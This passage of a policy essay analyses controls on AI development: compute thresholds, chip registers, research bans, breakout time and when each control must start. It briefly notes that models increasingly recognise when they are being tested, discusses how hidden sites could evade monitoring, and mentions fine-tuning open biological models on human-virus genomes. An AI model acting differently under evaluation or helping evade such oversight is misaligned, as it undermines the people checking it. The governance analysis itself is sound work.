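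Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published an even smaller model in *Less is More*. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, better than several large language models of the time, but only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four H100s, so two servers could finish it in less than a day.

These models show that a suitable design can greatly reduce the computation needed for a narrow task, but not that it can do the same for general ability. Each model learns only one kind of puzzle, so one trained on sudoku cannot read a sentence or plan an experiment. A small model that learned many unrelated skills, including ones its designers had not prepared it for, would be stronger evidence for Byrnes's view.

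### Specialised models below the thresholds

A narrow system can be dangerous too. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and can propose new sequences. They could help scientists develop medicines, but they might also help someone make a virus more harmful. To address this risk, the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

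Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the 6N formula, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A thousand H100s, too few for satellites to identify, could train it in about two months. Two servers would need eleven years, so training even this specialised model is impractical with only a few machines.

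Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, but similar methods could work for viruses that infect people. To reduce that risk, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But the model's weights are public, so someone with those genomes could try to fine-tune the model on them.

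Lowering the general threshold far enough to cover these models would also cover a great deal of harmless work. A separate rule for models trained on dangerous biological data would be more precise. Governments could also require companies that make DNA to check their orders and customers. These checks can stop a project however little computation it used, because a design has to be physically made before it can infect anyone. They would give much less protection against a general system that could cause harm through software alone.

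### Which controls would still work

If a dangerous general system needed only a few machines, searching for hidden chips would be nearly useless. The draft treaty limits unmonitored hardware to the equivalent of 16 H100s. By Byrnes's figure for the RTX 4090, that is about 190 cards, so almost any owner would be below the limit. By January 2023, people had apparently bought 130,000 of these cards, mostly for gaming PCs. Registering every gaming PC would be extremely intrusive, and could still fail if one unregistered machine were enough to build the system.

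Controls on knowledge, including restrictions on research into new methods, would become much more important, and they would have to work before a method became public. Scher and colleagues include research restrictions in their treaty partly for this reason, and acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. Whistleblowers could still expose a secret project, but a group of three people would include few potential witnesses.

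Monitoring large data centres would still have some value, because it could slow the search for a new method and prevent people from scaling it up. A method that gives human-level ability on one gaming PC would presumably give much more on 100,000 AI chips. But Byrnes doubts that keeping the largest systems in responsible hands would be enough. An AI capable of helping to cause a pandemic could do so even if someone else had a better one. Governments would therefore also have to protect the likely targets, by securing important software and preparing for outbreaks.

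### How the odds change the value of controlling compute

The value of controlling compute depends on how soon someone is likely to find a low-compute method. Suppose the chance of someone finding one is h each year. The probability that nobody has found one after k years is then (1 − h)^k. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of years a limit on compute would keep working, if nothing else weakened it.

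| Chance each year | Chance within 10 years | Average protection from a 10-year limit | Average protection from a 30-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 years | 26 years |
| 5% | 40% | 8 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 65% | 6 years | 9 years |
| 20% | 89% | 4 years | 4 years |

In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away and expected it to come from a new method. If we take 15 years as his even-odds date, the chance is roughly 5% a year. Someone who finds the case against him persuasive might say 1%. This disagreement matters a lot for a treaty that has to last for decades, but hardly at all for a ten-year limit, which would give at least seven and a half years of protection on average at either rate.

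Even a fairly high chance of a low-compute method is therefore a poor reason to give up on controlling compute now. Yudkowsky supports such controls, although he thinks a mind might need little hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) proposes monitoring all large data centres because training the best models still takes so many chips.

The annual chance could rise from a few per cent to 20% if AI systems began to search for new learning methods on a large scale. A thirty-year limit would then protect for only about four years on average. A cap on individual training runs would do little to prevent such a search, but a cap on compute for capabilities research, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would slow it directly.

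## Can research and know-how be restricted?

A cap on computing power limits how much computation a developer may use, but not how efficiently. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, a developer who obeyed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra in about three years. If they cut it threefold a year, it would take a little over six.

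For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They worry more about sudden jumps than steady progress, which would at least give officials some warning that the cap was becoming less effective. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they would avoid it if they saw another way.

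### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- training across many scattered sites, or training designed to evade the FLOP limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two are included because efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide, and a simpler way of making chips could create a supply that nobody tracks.

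Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Member states would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. The list is broad so that a company in one country cannot hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, with each government able to blame the others.

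*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would restrict such work only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The broader rule would cover a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects, even before anyone knew whether it worked, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless university research.

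### How inspectors would look for banned research

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would take reports from people who accidentally discovered something banned. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and could place auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and any contract that forbade them to speak would be void.

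*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way of finding secret projects. For known companies, he favours AI systems that read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

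It may be easier to catch people using a discovery than making it. The treaty would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a group that secretly found a better method could not use it on a monitored cluster without showing inspectors unfamiliar code. That would keep the method off the world's largest computers, but the group could still use it at a hidden site.

Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvement. If models kept improving while compute and methods were supposedly frozen, someone would probably be breaking the rules. But researchers cannot predict abilities precisely enough to say what counts as unexplained, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate. Testing would also provide no information about models that inspectors never see.

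A ban on research could make a compute limit last much longer even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He calls the figure speculative. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling tenfold a year, so that a 100-fold safety margin lasts two years without a ban. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the margin would last twenty years. Research usually has diminishing returns, though, so a tenth of the effort would probably produce more than a tenth of the progress. If it produced a third, the margin would last six years, which is still three times as long as without a ban. A sudden breakthrough by one of the remaining groups could shorten that.

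### How many people would need watching

Interviews and job checks are practical only if few people can do the banned work. Scher and colleagues think the number is in the thousands or tens of thousands, based on figures like these:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | under 150 |
| Listed contributors to six leading models | 2,700 |
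| Researchers at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

Tens of thousands of people is a manageable number. If 75 interviewers each saw two people a day, they could interview 30,000 in a working year. Governments could also pay them to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept former weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

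The estimate is reasonable for the people now advancing the frontier, but less convincing for everyone who could advance it. Lists of contributors show who did the work, and many others might have learned to do it if a company had hired them. DeepSeek-V3 had only 199 listed contributors. Copying an existing model also takes less originality than inventing one, so more people could help a secret project catch up. If a treaty lasted decades, a new generation could learn the subject from textbooks and papers that are already public. But some of today's experts would retire or lose their skills, and fewer students would prepare for an illegal career.

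Governments are harder to check than individuals. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that won't cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research. Even a state with no secret programme might then be unable to prove that it has none.

### Bombs, encryption and bird flu

The United States has tried harder to control knowledge about nuclear weapons than any other kind of knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making these weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

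In 1979 the US government used the law to try to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but a newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. The article came out that November.

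The secret became public, but nobody is known to have built a bomb from the article. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, and that requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public information to produce a credible design for an ordinary nuclear bomb. The scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium has probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear states to nine.

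Encryption software needs no scarce material, and attempts to control it failed. Until 1996 American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. American companies had to sell weakened products abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in one of these products in eight days. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

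In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them and the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year. But nobody found a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, and the board changed its mind after the two teams revised their papers. Both papers appeared in full in mid-2012, after the dispute had delayed them by several months.

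| Knowledge | People able to use it | Scarce equipment or material | Can the product be copied? | What control achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon designs | Few at first | Essential | No | Designs leaked, but few states have built bombs |
| Strong encryption | Many | None | Yes, at once | Very little after 1991 |
| H5N1 experiments | Specialised laboratories | Some | Yes, the virus reproduces | A delay of months |
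| Frontier AI methods | Thousands to tens of thousands | Essential for large runs | Yes, at once | Not yet tried |

AI methods are as easy to copy as encryption software, but using them to train a frontier model currently takes equipment that is almost as hard to hide as a uranium plant. Governments can therefore tolerate some leaks, because a person who learns the method still lacks the chips. If training needed only a few servers, governments would need a research ban most, because chip controls would no longer work well. But the ban would also be at its weakest, because many more people could use a leaked method, as they can with encryption. A research ban therefore works best alongside chip controls.

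The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in an important way, because someone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit, which is not possible with a bomb.

### Secrecy inside companies

AI companies already restrict knowledge for their own reasons. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and competitors built their businesses on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

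Keeping training methods secret seems to gain AI companies months. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method in a paper. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. An engineer can remember one and take it to a new job.

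Stronger security at AI companies would still help a treaty, because methods are easiest to contain when nobody outside the company has learned them. But commercial secrecy also hides research from regulators. A company could keep its discoveries from rivals and still use them to build a more dangerous model.

### China's draft export controls

China is making the most ambitious current attempt by a government to control AI know-how. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The full list of 40 technologies also covers biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

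Some of the AI entries concern obvious dangers. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export AI tools that help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

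The exemptions are broad. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that most AI technology could still leave the country freely. Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Companies that want to open-source a technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export.

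The exemption for public work is sensible, because a government cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. The automatic licences, however, are a policy choice. In July, the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that the ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could have changed how Chinese companies release model weights. The October draft suggests that Beijing still values open-source influence more than secrecy, at least for most models.

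China's draft would do little for a treaty on dangerous AI, since it limits who may receive a technology but leaves Chinese companies free to develop it. Its most useful part may be that, until the final rules take effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Officials will therefore learn which companies have these technologies and who wants them. A treaty's research agency would need similar information.

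### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, job checks and whistleblower rewards all depend on research needing people. If AI systems could do the research alone, a secret project would need only hardware and a copy of a capable model, and there would be no researchers' passports or salaries to trace. Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to become far less effective.

The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a joint statement reported by Clark. The statement asks the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They have unusually good information, though companies also have reasons to make their technology sound powerful.

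A separate question is whether automated research would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for this roughly as

a + b × c > 1.

Here a measures whether better methods make further improvements easier or harder to find, and by how much. The easier they are to find, the higher a is. The effect of more capable AI on the speed of research is b, and the effect of better methods on AI capability is c. Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. In most industries a is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. If a were 0.5 for AI, b × c would have to exceed 0.5 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

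Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the combined effect was below the point of self-sustaining acceleration but rising. AI systems are increasingly useful for finding better algorithms. They may still lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case the supply of skilled people limits how much they can speed up research. AI systems could also become very good at improving scores on AI research tests without becoming much better at other work.

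Automation would make some kinds of enforcement easier. Inspectors can record everything an AI system does without violating anyone's privacy at home, and AI reviewers can read far more code than people can. Scher also suggests keeping models bad at AI research by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This limit would make the models much less useful to programmers, and the proposal comes late, because anyone can already download open-weight models that handle long programming tasks.

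### Whether research still needs a lot of compute

If research needs many chips, governments could control it by controlling the chips, even when AI systems do all the thinking. The evidence only partly supports this idea. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total.

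The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could complete about 200 projects of that size in a year at 40% utilisation. Sixteen chips are far too few to test ideas at large scale, so a small secret group could produce many promising methods without knowing which would work in a frontier model.

A larger hidden site would have much less trouble. In a year, 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could run about 125 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. The site could also use copies of an AI model as research staff. One server with eight B300 chips has handled ten long requests to Kimi K3 at once. At that rate, B300s equivalent to 10,000 H100s could run about 5,000 copies, roughly the number of researchers at the top AI companies. The copies and the experiments would need the same chips, so the site could not run both at full scale.

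Nobody outside the companies knows how much a compute shortage would slow automated research, and published studies disagree. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a severe shortage would lower b, because more AI researchers would add little without chips to test their ideas. A limit on research compute could then keep progress from accelerating. If small experiments and careful reasoning were enough to make progress, the same limit would have much less effect.

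Monitored chips are the best place to intervene. Software that checks inference for other forbidden work could also check for AI research. Users would try to disguise their requests, and the software would miss anyone with private hardware, but a secret project would still have to supply all its own chips.

### Free inquiry, lost benefits and surveillance

Research bans restrict what people may think about, discuss and publish, which is a much greater intrusion than restricting who may own 10,000 chips. In the United States they would also face a constitutional challenge, since the *Progressive* case left the main question open and later courts treated computer code as speech. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and can forbid inventors from publishing patents that threaten national security. Scientists have also sometimes accepted limits voluntarily,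 as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. These precedents show that societies will tolerate narrow bans, but a ban on improving the main methods of a huge industry would be much broader.

A ban on research could sacrifice very large benefits. Better general methods might speed up medicine and science as well as make AI more dangerous, and nobody can list the discoveries that would be lost. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, preserving some of the benefits. They accept losing the rest because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 10% has good reason to consider the trade, but should reject it if they think the risk is one in a million.

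A government that interviews scientists, reads their code and records where they work could also use those powers against political opponents. Scher acknowledges this danger and prefers measures that are harder to abuse, such as whistleblower channels. He and his colleagues also argue that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people might control it. That is a reasonable answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but not to a critic who thinks ordinary regulation would prevent that concentration of power.

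The hardest problem in practice may be deciding which research to restrict. A better way to train a model of proteins might also improve a general chatbot, and researchers often cannot tell in advance whether it will. The problem is especially hard for safety research. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which then made chatbots far more useful and profitable. The treaty is meant to give people time to make advanced AI safe, so banning such work could defeat its purpose.

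Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's research division answer questions and adjust the rules, as an American agency does for nuclear secrets. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, which would prevent many accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. This seems workable for a few thousand projects at known organisations. It would be much harder for millions of programmers, so the rules would have to focus on people with the skills and hardware to make a difference.

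## How early must each control begin?

A control on AI development has to be working before events make it useless. The latest date for adopting it is therefore

latest start = date the control could no longer work − lead time,

where the lead time runs from the decision to adopt the control to the day it works. Suppose a search for hidden chips takes a year to organise, and the owners of those chips will be able to train a dangerous model from December 2029. Governments then have to order the search by December 2028. If they order it six months later, the owners get six months in which nobody is looking for them.

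Nobody knows exactly when the danger will come or how long a government will need to prepare. A government that wants to be fairly sure of acting in time has to assume that the danger will come early and that preparing will take longer than planned.

Lead times also add up when one control depends on another. Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs verified disclosure of how companies use their compute. Even rules that don't mention compute need it. For example, if a company had to wait before using a new model in its own research, it could otherwise use unchecked chips to break the rule. The lead time for each of these rules therefore includes the time needed to set up disclosure.

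### Changes that are hard to reverse

In August 2026, Barnett described 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rated how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversing it would be | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including much longer inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can run and spread without human help |
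| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better distributed training; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

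These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Barnett rates improvements in distributed training as only difficult to reverse, but the methods are published algorithms, which governments can't withdraw any more than they can other algorithms. Governments could, however, reduce the supply of small, unmonitored clusters on which to use them.

The reversible pathways may be just as urgent. Barnett marks eight of them as possible direct causes of a dangerous model being created, including states refusing inspections. A government can reverse its refusal in a week, but if a developer trained a dangerous model while inspectors were shut out, nobody could later prove that every copy was gone.

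Barnett also warns that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. The first date in the formula may become clear only after it has passed, so Barnett recommends acting early instead of waiting for better signals. That advice is sound for cheap steps, such as counting chips, but harder to judge for expensive ones.

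### Chips sold before a register begins

The simplest way to start a chip register is to record new sales, because few companies make the chips. Chips sold earlier stay outside the register until someone finds them or they wear out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 39 million by the end of 2026.

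The table shows what would happen if manufacturers registered every chip they sold from then on and growth continued at the same rate. We assume that a fifth of the remaining older chips fail or are scrapped each year, which gives them an average life of about five years.

| End of year | All chips (H100-equivalents) | Older chips still working | Older chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 39 million | 39 million | 100% |
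| 2027 | 101 million | 31 million | 31% |
| 2028 | 264 million | 25 million | 9% |
| 2029 | 685 million | 20 million | 3% |

The growth rate is uncertain too. Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales growth has since slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

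By the end of 2029, the register would cover 97% of the world's AI computing power. The other 3% would be 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's estimated training in a day and a half if they were all in one place.

Most of the older chips are in large data centres whose owners are not hiding them, and inspectors could add these to the register later. The danger is the chips that nobody finds. If a search found 99% of the 39 million, 390,000 would remain, enough for 39 hidden sites with 10,000 each. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, it would take more than 16 years for their number to fall below 10,000, and if only a tenth failed each year, it would take 35.

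Starting both the register and the search a year later would leave 2.6 times as many hidden chips if the same share escaped. If a fifth failed each year, the extra chips would take more than four additional years to wear out.

Better training methods would meanwhile make each surviving chip more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year and a fifth of the hidden chips failed, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could the year before. At that failure rate, waiting for old chips to wear out works only if the compute needed falls by less than a factor of 1.25 a year, far slower than recent estimates. A chip register that starts late therefore also needs a fairly effective limit on research.

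Announcing a register long in advance could also increase the number of hidden chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Both measures could begin before any register exists, and they would keep more new chips where inspectors could later find them.

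### Breakout time

A limit also has to leave enough time to catch someone who breaks it. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what an agreement permits to a weapon or, in this case, a dangerous AI system.

The idea is best known from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American officials estimated beforehand that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal was meant to extend this to at least a year by cutting the number of centrifuges, limiting the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and limiting enrichment to 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a bomb. Iran could still have broken the deal, but other governments would have had about a year to notice and respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In 2023 a senior US defence official estimated that Iran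 could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

A proposal from September 2026 would set limits on AI in the same way. Regulators would ask how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to make a permitted system dangerous, instead of whether the system is dangerous in itself. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself or help someone commit a biological attack.

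It aims for a breakout time of two to three years, longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If regulators thought they had three years but had overestimated by a factor of three, they would still have one year to act.

The main difference from uranium is that a permitted AI system can help build its successor. Having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half faster to enrich. Suppose an AI project needs 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system, and the better system then speeds up research so that the rest takes only 6 months. A limit at 60% gives a breakout time of 18 months, while a limit at 80% gives 6. If AI did not help and both steps took 12 months, raising the limit from 60% to 80% would reduce the breakout time from 24 months to 12. When AI speeds up research, the breakout time is shorter to begin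 with, and raising the limit removes a larger share of it (in this example, two-thirds instead of half).

Breakout time can also shrink while the limit stays the same. If someone publishes a better training method, any violator can use it. The proposal would therefore let the authority tighten the limits at any time, by lowering either the permitted ability or the number of chips one organisation may hold.

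According to the proposal, freezing development at today's level would miss the target because AI that can do all AI research may be only one or two years away at the current pace. The proposal suggests deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. Deleting them would achieve little, because copies might survive and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind Fable 5.1 on one general index.

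Taking away chips looks more promising. In a simulation using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a company that kept only a tenth of its research compute took about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to get from one level of ability to the next as with constant compute. On these figures, a breakout time of one year would become at least three and a half years, even if no models were deleted. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have less than a tenth of a leading company's compute, so it should take longer still unless it found a much more efficient method.

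A state that leaves an agreement openly is in a much better position, because it can take over every monitored data centre on its territory. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for AI research, and that this compute could produce very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040*, therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a violator would lose its data centres.

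Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this might not be quick enough. Once AI systems are rapidly improving AI, a violation could be detected several days too late. The violator might also copy the weights and its new methods elsewhere just before losing its data centres, which would give it a large lead in the race to rebuild. A breakout time calculated for hidden chips could therefore be badly misleading if applied to the states that own most of the world's chips.

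### How much time a cap on research could buy

Limits that slow research can keep other controls working longer. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

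The estimate depends on how much research relies on compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut its research compute to about a quarter. If the relationship from the simulation holds, research would take about three times as long. Six months of work would take eighteen, a delay of one year. The delay would be shorter if researchers can do most of their work with small experiments and careful reasoning.

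*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which compute matters even more. It measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that better methods also depend on growing compute. If compute grows half as fast, two years of progress therefore take four. By contrast, the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that if compute stopped growing, better methods alone would maintain about half of the progress, though the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The effect of a cap could therefore be much larger or smaller than a year.

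Dean and Larsen's delay also requires companies to comply closely with the 15% cap on compute for capabilities research. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from strong auditing applies to all compute, a company could use 21% for this research, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

A percentage cap also allows more compute as companies buy chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, 15% of its total in mid-2028 would equal 64% of its total in January 2027. To keep the limit from rising, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as an absolute amount.

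Foreign competitors limit how long one country can keep a cap in place. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models and methods to learn from. It therefore expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most about a year. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

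Waiting periods seem to cause shorter delays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

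A much longer wait might do more. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that compute caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more effect in the long term. It slightly favours caps, though ideally both would be used. Because caps act immediately, a government short of time has a strong reason to start with them.

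### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do its own research have changed a lot in 2026. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The earlier is an *automated coder*, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The later is a *superhuman AI researcher*, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

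In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Until then, even the group member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028.

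Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from the testing nonprofit METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

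This evidence is serious but not strong enough to settle the date. METR's estimate covers a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. One of the extrapolations uses employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still estimated that AI research was below the point at which it would keep accelerating by itself.

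Planners can reasonably use both an early date and a later one. The table uses the end of 2027, from the November forecast, and the end of 2030, from the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal. In that proposal, published before the August update, members' median dates for an automated coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

Estimates of when hidden training could spread cover a similar range. If a dangerous model took 10^28 FLOP to train today, about ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could start a year-long run to match it in about autumn 2028. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the site could start that run in late 2030.

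| Control | It comes too late if | Lead time | Latest start for end of 2027 | Latest start for end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cap on training or research compute | A company has already trained a dangerous model | Up to 4 months | August 2027 | August 2030 |
| Chip registration | Enough chips for a dangerous run are in unknown hands | 4–12 months | December 2026 to August 2027 | December 2029 to August 2030 |
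| International training limit | Hidden sites can train a dangerous model | 1–2 years | December 2025 to December 2026 | December 2028 to December 2029 |
| Research limits | Methods that need little compute are public | 1–3 years (assumed) | December 2024 to December 2026 | December 2027 to December 2029 |
| Security of weights against states | Someone has stolen a dangerous model | 2–4 years (assumed) | December 2023 to December 2025 | December 2026 to December 2028 |
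| On-chip mechanisms | Too many chips in use lack them | 4–7 years | December 2020 to December 2023 | December 2023 to December 2026 |

None of these lead times includes the negotiation of a treaty, which could take longer than everything else.

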